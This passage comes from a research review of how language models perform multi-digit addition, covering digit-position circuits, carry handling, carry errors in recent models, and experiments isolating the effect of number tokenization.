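Here n_c is the number of problems with digit pair c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those problems, and μ is its mean activity on all problems. The score is high if the activity differs a lot between digit pairs and little between problems with the same pair. If a neuron averaged 2 for half of the problems and 0 for the other half, with a variance of 1 within each pair, its score would be 1.

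The neurons that score above a threshold for one digit position form a candidate circuit for that position. The researchers looked only at layers after the attention heads have brought both numbers to the last token position, which happens at layers 15 and 16 in Llama 3 8B. The circuits for different digit positions shared few neurons. They were also large, together including about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers.

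### Changing one digit of the answer

A neuron with a high Fisher score varies with the digits but may not affect the answer. To test for an effect, Baeumel and colleagues copied a circuit's activity from one problem into another. Suppose the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and the copied activity comes from 261 + 512 = 773. If the units circuit controls only the last digit, copying its activity should change the answer from 578 to 573.

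The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number across 200 pairs of problems that differed only in the second number.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
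| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results are strong for the 8B Llama and OLMo 2, because the model has to choose one token out of about a thousand. By comparison, when Levy and Geva changed the circular code for one digit of an input number, they got the exact intended answer at most 15% of the time.

However, the circuits aren't completely separate. In Llama 3 8B, changing the units circuit raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of an answer with both the tens and units digits of the second problem's answer by 11 points. About 30 points went to numbers that didn't combine digits from the two answers. In OLMo 2, changing the units circuit sometimes changed only the hundreds digit. The published figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold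 that worked best for each circuit.

The weaker effects in the 70B model have no clear explanation. The model may have more backup routes for each digit, or the Fisher score may miss more of the important neurons.

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 produce the whole answer in one step, so these findings, like those from Levy and Geva's digit probes, are more surprising than they would be for a single-digit model, which has to produce the digits separately anyway.

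### What happens to the carry

The problems used to find the circuits had no carries, which is the easiest case for independent digits. Baeumel and colleagues then tested whether copying a circuit's activity from a problem with a carry would also transfer the carry. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, they copied the units circuit's activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should change to 582 if the units circuit also controlled the carry, and to 572 if it controlled only the units digit.

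The probability of answers like 572 rose much more. The result was similar for carries from the tens to the hundreds. The researchers infer that the model handles carries separately, but they didn't find the components responsible. Their selection method could have missed neurons that respond only to carries, because the original problems didn't involve any carries.

The digit-position circuits therefore don't yet explain how Llama 3 solves 147 + 255. Three independent column sums would give 3, 9 and 12, and something has to turn these into 402.

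### The weaker evidence from Gemma 2

Gemma 2 9B writes only the hundreds digit at the first step. At that step, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each late layer belonged to the hundreds circuit. A large tens circuit appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly disappeared, and there was no units circuit.

This pattern fits the one-digit lookahead rule. None of the problems had a carry, so the tens digits couldn't affect the first digit of the answer, but the model processed them anyway. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit checks for a carry.

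The intervention adds little evidence for separate circuits. Copying the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the second problem's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points, but the researchers call the test "somewhat trivial". Replacing most of the neurons in the late MLPs would likely change the answer whether or not the model had separate circuits. In Llama 3, the main evidence for separate circuits was that the other digits stayed the same, but here the output had no second digit to check.

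The abstract states that digit-position circuits exist regardless of tokenization, but for Gemma 2 the paper shows only that many neurons are sensitive to the digit the model is about to write and some to the digit after it. A stronger test would change the tens circuit in problems such as 147 + 255. If that circuit supplies the carry, changing it should switch the first digit of the answer between 3 and 4.

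### The order in which Llama 3 forms its answer

*Addition in Four Movements* traces the same process layer by layer in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Yan trained probes on the vector at the end of prompts such as "Calculate: 147 + 255 =" and describes four stages: recognizing the structure of the problem, computing carries and the sum, separating the digits, and producing the answer.

| Information | Where it becomes readable in the 32 layers |
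|---|---|
| Structure of the problem | Nearly always correct by layer 14 |
| Carries in each column | Rises from layer 14, nearly always correct by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range of ten numbers | Nearly always correct from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after layer 28 |
| The right answer as the top prediction | First appears in layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

The first row may reflect comparison more than formula structure. The probe had to distinguish a + b, b + a and a + a, where a was always larger than b. It could do this by reading whether the first number was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second.

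The order of the third and fourth rows is also doubtful. The sum probes needed only the last digit, so their success at layer 19 means this digit is already readable there. The separate digit probes may have needed later layers because they had less data, with 1,000 problems in total compared with 400 for each possible sum in the sum test. The results therefore don't show that Llama 3 first forms a complete sum and then splits it into digits.

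The result for carries is more useful because carries become readable in layers 14 to 19, which overlap with the layers where Baeumel and colleagues changed individual digits. Llama 3 8B thus has information about carries while it could still adjust the digits. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the model uses the information this way.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) gives some causal evidence about the timing. Its interventions place a boundary near layer 16, after which three-digit addition depends almost entirely on the last position and the model largely doesn't need its later attention layers. The researchers also found directions that change individual digits of the answer. Directions taken from one context worked in another only after being rotated to fit. The model may therefore represent the same digit differently from one sum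 to the next, which could be one reason copying a circuit's activity doesn't always give the intended answer.

### A bag of heuristics sorted by digit

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of digit-position circuits. If so, the two explanations are compatible, because each circuit is a group of heuristic neurons. The evidence so far favors this view, at least for sums without carries.

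The researchers looked at the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B. Many had simple patterns like those in Nikankin and colleagues' study, and the pattern usually matched the neuron's circuit. For example, one neuron in the units circuit responded to answers ending in 6, and one in the tens circuit responded when the first number's tens digit was 0. The researchers don't report what share of the neurons fit.

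The interventions can't distinguish between the two views. Suppose a model has only separate heuristic neurons, some for even sums, some for sums divisible by 5 and some for ranges. Copying the activity of all neurons that respond to the units digit would still change the last digit of the answer, as it would in a model with a dedicated units circuit. The experiment shows that neurons fall into groups by the digit they influence, but it doesn't show that the neurons in each group work together in one procedure.

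The two studies also report circuits of very different sizes, but they selected neurons in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in the late layers to preserve most of the model's performance, whereas the digit-position circuits contain about 60%. The Fisher score used to select the digit-position circuits picks out every neuron whose activity depends on a digit, including many that may hardly affect the answer. Repeating the intervention with only Nikankin and colleagues' neurons, sorted by digit, would show whether a much smaller group can control each digit.

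Ranges that cross a boundary between hundreds involve more than one digit, and they could help with carries. For 147 + 255, a neuron for sums from 390 to 410 would promote both 392 and 402, and neurons for the tens digit could then distinguish between them. Digit-position circuits alone have no equivalent, which is another reason to see them as an incomplete way of organizing the heuristics.

### Carry errors in newer models

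Carry errors were still common in the leading models of 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and configurations on adding two numbers of equal length and writing only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually calculated the sum with a short program.

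Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried when the next column to the right added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. For example, 147 + 255 is 402, and a model makes this error if it writes 3 as the first digit, because the tens column adds up to 10 with the carry from the units. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places.

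| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit one of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One (inferred) | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three (inferred) | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One (inferred) | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% |

Bie and colleagues inferred how Claude and Gemini split numbers mainly from how the token count rises with each extra digit. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Close carry errors therefore aren't limited to models that write one digit at a time. The paper doesn't report where in a token these errors occur. If Llama 3's behavior is typical, a model with three-digit tokens should make most of them at the boundaries between tokens.

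The errors also look largely independent. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate, it would have an 86% chance of getting through 15. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries, comparing how many each model got right before its first carry error with the formula's prediction. Gemma 3 27B matched the prediction especially well. Several other models were less likely to fail at the last close carry.

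Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for such errors. They studied Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, without any carry, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the carry potential is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, the carry potential is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40.

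The model's estimate contains some random error, which matters most near a whole number. Suppose, for illustration, that the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate for 147 + 255 would then fall below 1 about 42% of the time, and the model would write 3. For 147 + 293, this would happen about 0.003% of the time.

Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors are concentrated where the carry potential is close to a whole number. When they plotted the model's final-layer vectors in two dimensions, the vectors formed a cluster for each output digit, with smaller groups inside it for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Wrong answers mostly lay between clusters. The plot is limited evidence, since any model's final vectors should group by the digit it is about to write. The probe results are more informative, because probes could still read the correct column sum and carry potential in many cases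 where the model wrote the wrong digit. The researchers used these two readings to detect and correct errors as the model wrote its answer.

On this account, a model can look more than one digit ahead, but not precisely enough. That would explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than chance on the hard cases in *The Lookahead Limitation*. But noise alone doesn't explain Mistral's results. Carry potentials range from 1.00 to 1.09 when the tens digits add up to 10 with no carry from the units, and from 1.00 to 1.08 when they add up to 9 with a carry. Mistral got 23% of the second kind of problem wrong. If the researchers chose digits evenly, about 20 of their 100 problems with a carry starting in the tens were of the first kind, so noise alone should have caused four or five errors. Mistral made none. It seems to treat a column sum of 10 as a clear case, as the one-digit rule predicts.

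The noise account also doesn't extend to multiplication, at least in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with up to about 3 billion parameters, including some from the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, on 16,991 multiplications. More carries generally meant lower accuracy, but in Qwen3.5-2B the errors didn't cluster near whole-number carry potentials. Wen and colleagues' formula fit these errors worse than a constant error rate did.

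Off-by-one errors were common only in the leading digits of Qwen3.5-2B's longest answers, where they made up 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column. In the tens column, 92.7% of wrong digits had the same parity as the right digit (both even or both odd), compared with 44% expected by chance. A missed carry changes a digit by one, which always changes its parity, so most of the errors in that column must have another cause.

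## Experiments that change the tokenization and hold the rest fixed

GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, while Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and more than 70 times as many parameters. The models also differ in design, training text and training methods, and OpenAI and Google built them five years apart. If the two models handle numbers differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

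Comparing more families doesn't remove the problem, because there are few families and their other differences aren't random. GPT-2 and Pythia, whose number tokens come from text frequency, are older than the rest. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3, which come from the same company, differ in vocabulary size and amount of training text as well as in how they split numbers. Qwen and Gemma 2 split numbers the same way but still gave different results on yes-or-no comparisons.

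Two kinds of experiment come closer to isolating the effect of tokenization. Researchers can train otherwise similar models on different number formats to see what models learn from each. They can also give one trained model the same number split into tokens in different ways, so the weights stay fixed.

### Training models only on addition

Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with about 320 million parameters only on addition problems, starting from random weights. In one condition, the numbers had one to nine digits and took up to three tokens each. In the other, the two numbers and their sum were all below 1000, so each was a single token. They used two random seeds and two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights), AdamW and Muon.

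| | Up to nine digits | Up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number added | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Largest sum | 1,999,999,998 | 999 |
| Possible problems | About 10¹⁸ | 500,500 |
| Repetition in training | Most problems at most once | About 1,000 times each |
| Accuracy on new sums | Near-perfect with both optimizers | Depended on optimizer and seed |
| Linear probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 | Near-perfect | Near chance |

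With longer numbers, both optimizers produced the same periodic code in the number embeddings. With single-token numbers, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and Muon's peaks didn't fall at the expected periods. Another probe mapped the embeddings onto a circle by last digit. Its accuracy was 84% for a model trained on longer numbers and 11% for one trained on single-token numbers, compared with 10% for guessing.

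Many of the single-token models may not have learned to add. The paper describes a jump in accuracy on new sums for only one of them, trained with AdamW, after 1.5 to 2 billion of the 3 billion training tokens. The AdamW model with the other seed didn't fit all the training problems. The lack of a periodic code in a model that hasn't learned to add is little evidence about how a model with single-token numbers adds when it succeeds. But if probes on the successful model were also near chance, as the paper's summary of this condition implies, then a model can add single-token numbers without a readable code for remainders.

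### Why the answer tokens are remainders

Fu and colleagues explain the contrast by what each answer token has to contain. In 417862 + 305471, the last groups of three digits add up to 862 + 471 = 1333, so the last answer token is 333 and the 1 carries to the next group. That group adds up to 417 + 305 + 1 = 723, so the answer is 723 · 333.

In general, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the groups in position i, counting from the right and starting at zero, and let γᵢ be the carry into that position. There is no carry into the last group, so γ₀ = 0. The total aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ is at most 999 + 999 + 1 = 1999, so the carry out is 0 or 1. An answer token can hold only 0 to 999, so it must be the total with 1000 subtracted if the total reaches 1000:

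cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

With single-digit tokens, the total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and the token can hold only 0 to 9. The same steps then give

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 10

In the three-digit condition, no sum reaches 1000. The training problems would therefore be the same under ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 or addition modulo 1111, and nothing in the task favors a periodic code.

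The formula for three-digit tokens assumes that the groups line up from the right. Llama 3's tokenizer, which the study used unless stated otherwise, groups digits from the left. If it did so here, the last tokens of the two numbers would differ in length in two-thirds of the problems, given an even mix of lengths from one to nine digits. The answer tokens would still be remainders, but the model would have to combine digits from neighboring tokens to compute them. Single-digit tokens avoid this complication because each covers one decimal place.

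The argument also doesn't explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Any wave that makes a whole number of turns in 1000 numbers has the same value at 333 and 1333, including waves with three or seven turns. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the training with up to six digits in other bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

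They attribute this to how the bases factor. A remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders after division by 2 and 5, and a remainder after division by 15 to a pair for 3 and 5. A remainder after division by 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime. But whenever a base-16 answer takes several tokens, those tokens are remainders too, so having to produce remainders is not enough to create a readable periodic code.

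For single-digit models, the formula shows that the task is addition modulo 10, but a model might not learn to place the digits on a circle. It could instead memorize a complete table of digit sums with and without a carry, which has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, compared with two million for groups of three digits. The tokenizers that Fu and colleagues describe have tokens of up to three or six digits, so their experiments don't test whether single-digit models do this.

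### The same problems with two tokenizers

The nine-digit and three-digit conditions differ in the number of distinct problems as well as the number of tokens. A model trained on the same 500,500 three-digit problems about 1,000 times each can memorize them, but memorization would fail on most nine-digit problems. The number of distinct problems could explain part of the contrast by itself.

A second comparison gives better evidence for an effect of tokenization because both models were given the same problems, addition with up to six digits. One tokenizer split six-digit numbers into two three-digit tokens, and the other kept most numbers whole. Only the model with three-digit tokens developed the periodic code.

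The comparison is still an imperfect control because a tokenizer that keeps six-digit numbers whole needs about a million number tokens instead of about a thousand, so each appears far less often in training. Fu and colleagues report spectra and probes for this pair of models but not accuracy, so the model with six-digit tokens may not have learned to add.

Models can learn a periodic code from ordinary text as well as from multi-token addition, and that code may help with later arithmetic. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two text-trained models on six- and nine-digit addition. The one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one whose training text contained random numbers. But random numbers also remove everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the periodic code may not explain the difference.

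### Training on text with different tokenizers

Singh and Strouse use the term "gold experiment" for training the same architecture on the same data with different number formats. Hugging Face came close to this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters, trained on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The models used GPT-2's tokenizer, Llama 3's tokenizer, a single-digit tokenizer from DeepSeek, or Llama 3's tokenizer with an added rule that groups digits from the right, so that 12345 becomes 12 · 345.

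The table gives the average accuracy on arithmetic problems after five solved examples. The problems covered all four basic operations, with whole numbers and decimals.

| Digits | GPT-2's tokenizer | Three digits, from the left | Three digits, from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
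| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Single-digit tokenization had a large advantage for numbers with three or more digits, even though the Llama 3 format encodes a three-digit whole number as one token. One possible reason is that a model using the Llama 3 format has to learn a thousand three-digit tokens from limited text, instead of ten single-digit ones.

The tokenizers also split ordinary words differently, and their vocabularies differ in size. Larger vocabularies need more parameters, so Hugging Face gave the models that used them fewer layers to keep the total parameter count about equal. But depth probably doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-2's vocabulary is the smallest of the three, so its model should have had the most layers, yet it scored lowest.

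The two versions of Llama 3's tokenizer allow the cleanest comparison because they share a vocabulary and differ only in how they group digits. Grouping from the right gave higher accuracy at every length. Hugging Face trained three extra models with different seeds to estimate random variation and found most of the improvements significant, except in multiplication. The differences between tokenizers were smaller on word problems.

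Equal training budgets are hard to define, as Singh and Strouse point out. The equation 417862 + 305471 = 723333 takes 20 tokens with single digits and 8 with groups of three. Training both models on the same number of tokens therefore gives the three-digit model 2.5 times as many such problems, while training both on the same problems gives the single-digit model 2.5 times as many tokens of computation. Hugging Face kept the number of tokens roughly equal, which should have favored the three-digit models on numbers and makes the single-digit result more striking. But a single-digit model also takes more steps to write each answer, so accuracy alone can't show whether it gained from simpler tokens or from the extra steps.

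### Regrouping digits in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse kept the model fixed and changed how the numbers in its input were split into tokens. They tested OpenAI models from 2023 on adding numbers with seven to nine digits. OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so they used commas to force a different split. The tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, but the digit tokens in 8,302,080 are 8, 302 and 080, which match the usual groups from the right.

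With eight solved examples in the prompt, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Each condition had 90 problems.

Adding commas changes the text as well as the tokenization, and numbers with commas are common in training text. Singh and Strouse therefore tried spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as with commas. To test whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation, they also tried adding spaces around the plus and equals signs, and using separators that grouped digits from the left. Neither helped. The last control is somewhat unnatural, since it produces numbers like 830,208,0, which the model sometimes "corrected" by adding zeros.

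The errors depended heavily on the length of the answer. In a larger test with 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 without commas got only 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both numbers. One such problem is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, where the tokens are

830 · 208 · 0 + 352 · 945 · 6 = 118 · 315 · 36

The last token of each input number covers only the units, but the last token of the answer covers tens and units. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which is the first digit of the second answer token, was wrong.

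Singh and Strouse suspect that this misalignment between the inputs and the answer is the cause, but misalignment doesn't always make the model fail. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, GPT-3.5 solved 844 of 900 problems without commas. In 600 of these, the two numbers had different lengths, so one of them didn't line up with the answer. The model could evidently solve most problems with one misaligned number but failed when neither number lined up. The mechanism is unknown because researchers outside OpenAI can't patch the model's activations.

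The remaining errors resemble the carry errors in Llama 3. With commas, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors in 1,300 problems. In 24 of them, the last digit of an answer token was off by one, which is where a carry from the next token would arrive. Accuracy didn't fall with the total number of carries, which suggests that carries inside a token caused few errors.

GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when it added the commas itself, by repeating the problem with commas before answering. Using commas only in the answer helped less, so the format of the inputs mattered too. Later 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 showed the same effect. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model.

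### Unfamiliar tokens in Llama 3 and Granite

With an open model, researchers can change the tokenizer without changing the text. Hugging Face did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Grouping digits from the right raised its average accuracy on addition from 69.9% to 79.1%, although the model was trained on numbers grouped from the left. After a few examples, the model also wrote its answers in the new grouping. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division didn't change significantly.

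When Hugging Face forced Llama 3 to use single-digit tokens, accuracy dropped quickly once numbers were longer than a few digits. Llama 3 has a token for each of the ten digits, but its training text rarely contained several of these tokens in a row without separators.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a preprint dated November 20, 2026, describes a similar problem in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, which has tokens for one to three digits. Sah built an exact calculator into the model's weights without training. When the calculator wrote its results as single-digit tokens, the number of correct answers on 60 school-level word problems fell from 41 to 22, with no gains. In 18 of the 19 lost problems, the calculator's results were right, but Granite misread them. For example, it continued from 1 · 2 · 4 · 5 as if the number were 1.2.4.5. A version that wrote the results in groups of up to three digits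 got 42 right.

That drop comes from a model with altered weights. To isolate the effect of the tokens, Sah gave unmodified Granite the same text and changed only how the last number was split. When the result of 5000 − 3755 was split as 1 · 2 · 4 · 5, the model again produced 1.2.4.5, but when it was split as 1 · 245, the model produced the correct next step, 1245 / 15 = 83. The model called its correct answer to 5 × 250 wrong when it was split as 1 · 2 · 5 · 0, but not when it was split as 1 · 250.

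This is the right kind of control, but the paper shows only these two examples, both taken from problems the altered model had failed. They show that the split alone can make Granite fail, but not how often it does. Sah also reports 36% accuracy with single-digit tokens and 73% with groups of three on 100 word problems, but apparently with the calculator in place. The preprint has one author and needs independent replication. The same method caused no such loss in Qwen 3.5 4B, which normally uses single-digit tokens, so Granite's unfamiliarity with these tokens is a more likely cause than any general weakness in them.

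Hugging Face's two experiments support this reading. Single-digit tokens gave the best results on longer numbers in models trained with them, but poor results in a model that wasn't. Changing the split after training therefore can't show what a model would have learned with that split from the start.

### A circuit study that could isolate tokenization

In the studies that trained models on different number formats, Hugging Face measured accuracy, and Fu and colleagues examined number embeddings. Their experiments show that the format can change performance and how the embeddings encode numbers. Neither study traced circuits, so they don't show whether the format also changes the components that compare or add numbers.

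A direct test would give every model the same vocabulary, containing all strings of one, two and three digits. One group of models would use all of these tokens and group digits from the left. A second group would do the same from the right. A third would use only the ten single-digit tokens and leave the longer ones unused. All the models would have the same number of layers and parameters and split ordinary words identically. The researcher would train them on the same text in the same order, then repeat the experiment with equal numbers of training tokens, since neither comparison is fair on its own.

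Each format would need several random seeds, because the single-token addition models learned different codes even with the same tokenizer and training problems. A difference between formats would count as an effect of tokenization only if it were clearly larger than the differences between seeds. The researcher would also have to compare components by function rather than location, because the same function can end up in a different head in each run.

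The models must also be good at the task. Hugging Face's best model got only 26% on three-digit arithmetic, so models of that size would need easier problems or additional training on arithmetic. A version that needs less compute could train small models only on addition with up to six digits, as Fu and colleagues did, but include single-digit tokens as one of the formats.

The most useful prompts would change one digit at a time. In 382 + 634, changing 382 to 362 lowers the sum from 1016 to 996 and removes the carry into the thousands. In 111382 + 111634, the same change removes a carry that crosses one token boundary in the three-digit formats and two in the single-digit format. Patching could show whether the models transmit that carry through similar heads and MLPs.

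Researchers could answer a narrower question with existing models. Llama 3 normally reads 42 as one token, but a researcher can make it read 4 and 2 as separate tokens, then take the vector at the 2 in a middle layer and substitute it for the vector at 42 in a normal run. If the model's answer to a sum doesn't change, the model has rebuilt a usable form of the number from its digits, and the later part of its addition circuit can work with either format. If the substitution fails but the model still answers correctly from the separate digits, it probably handles the two formats differently beyond that layer.
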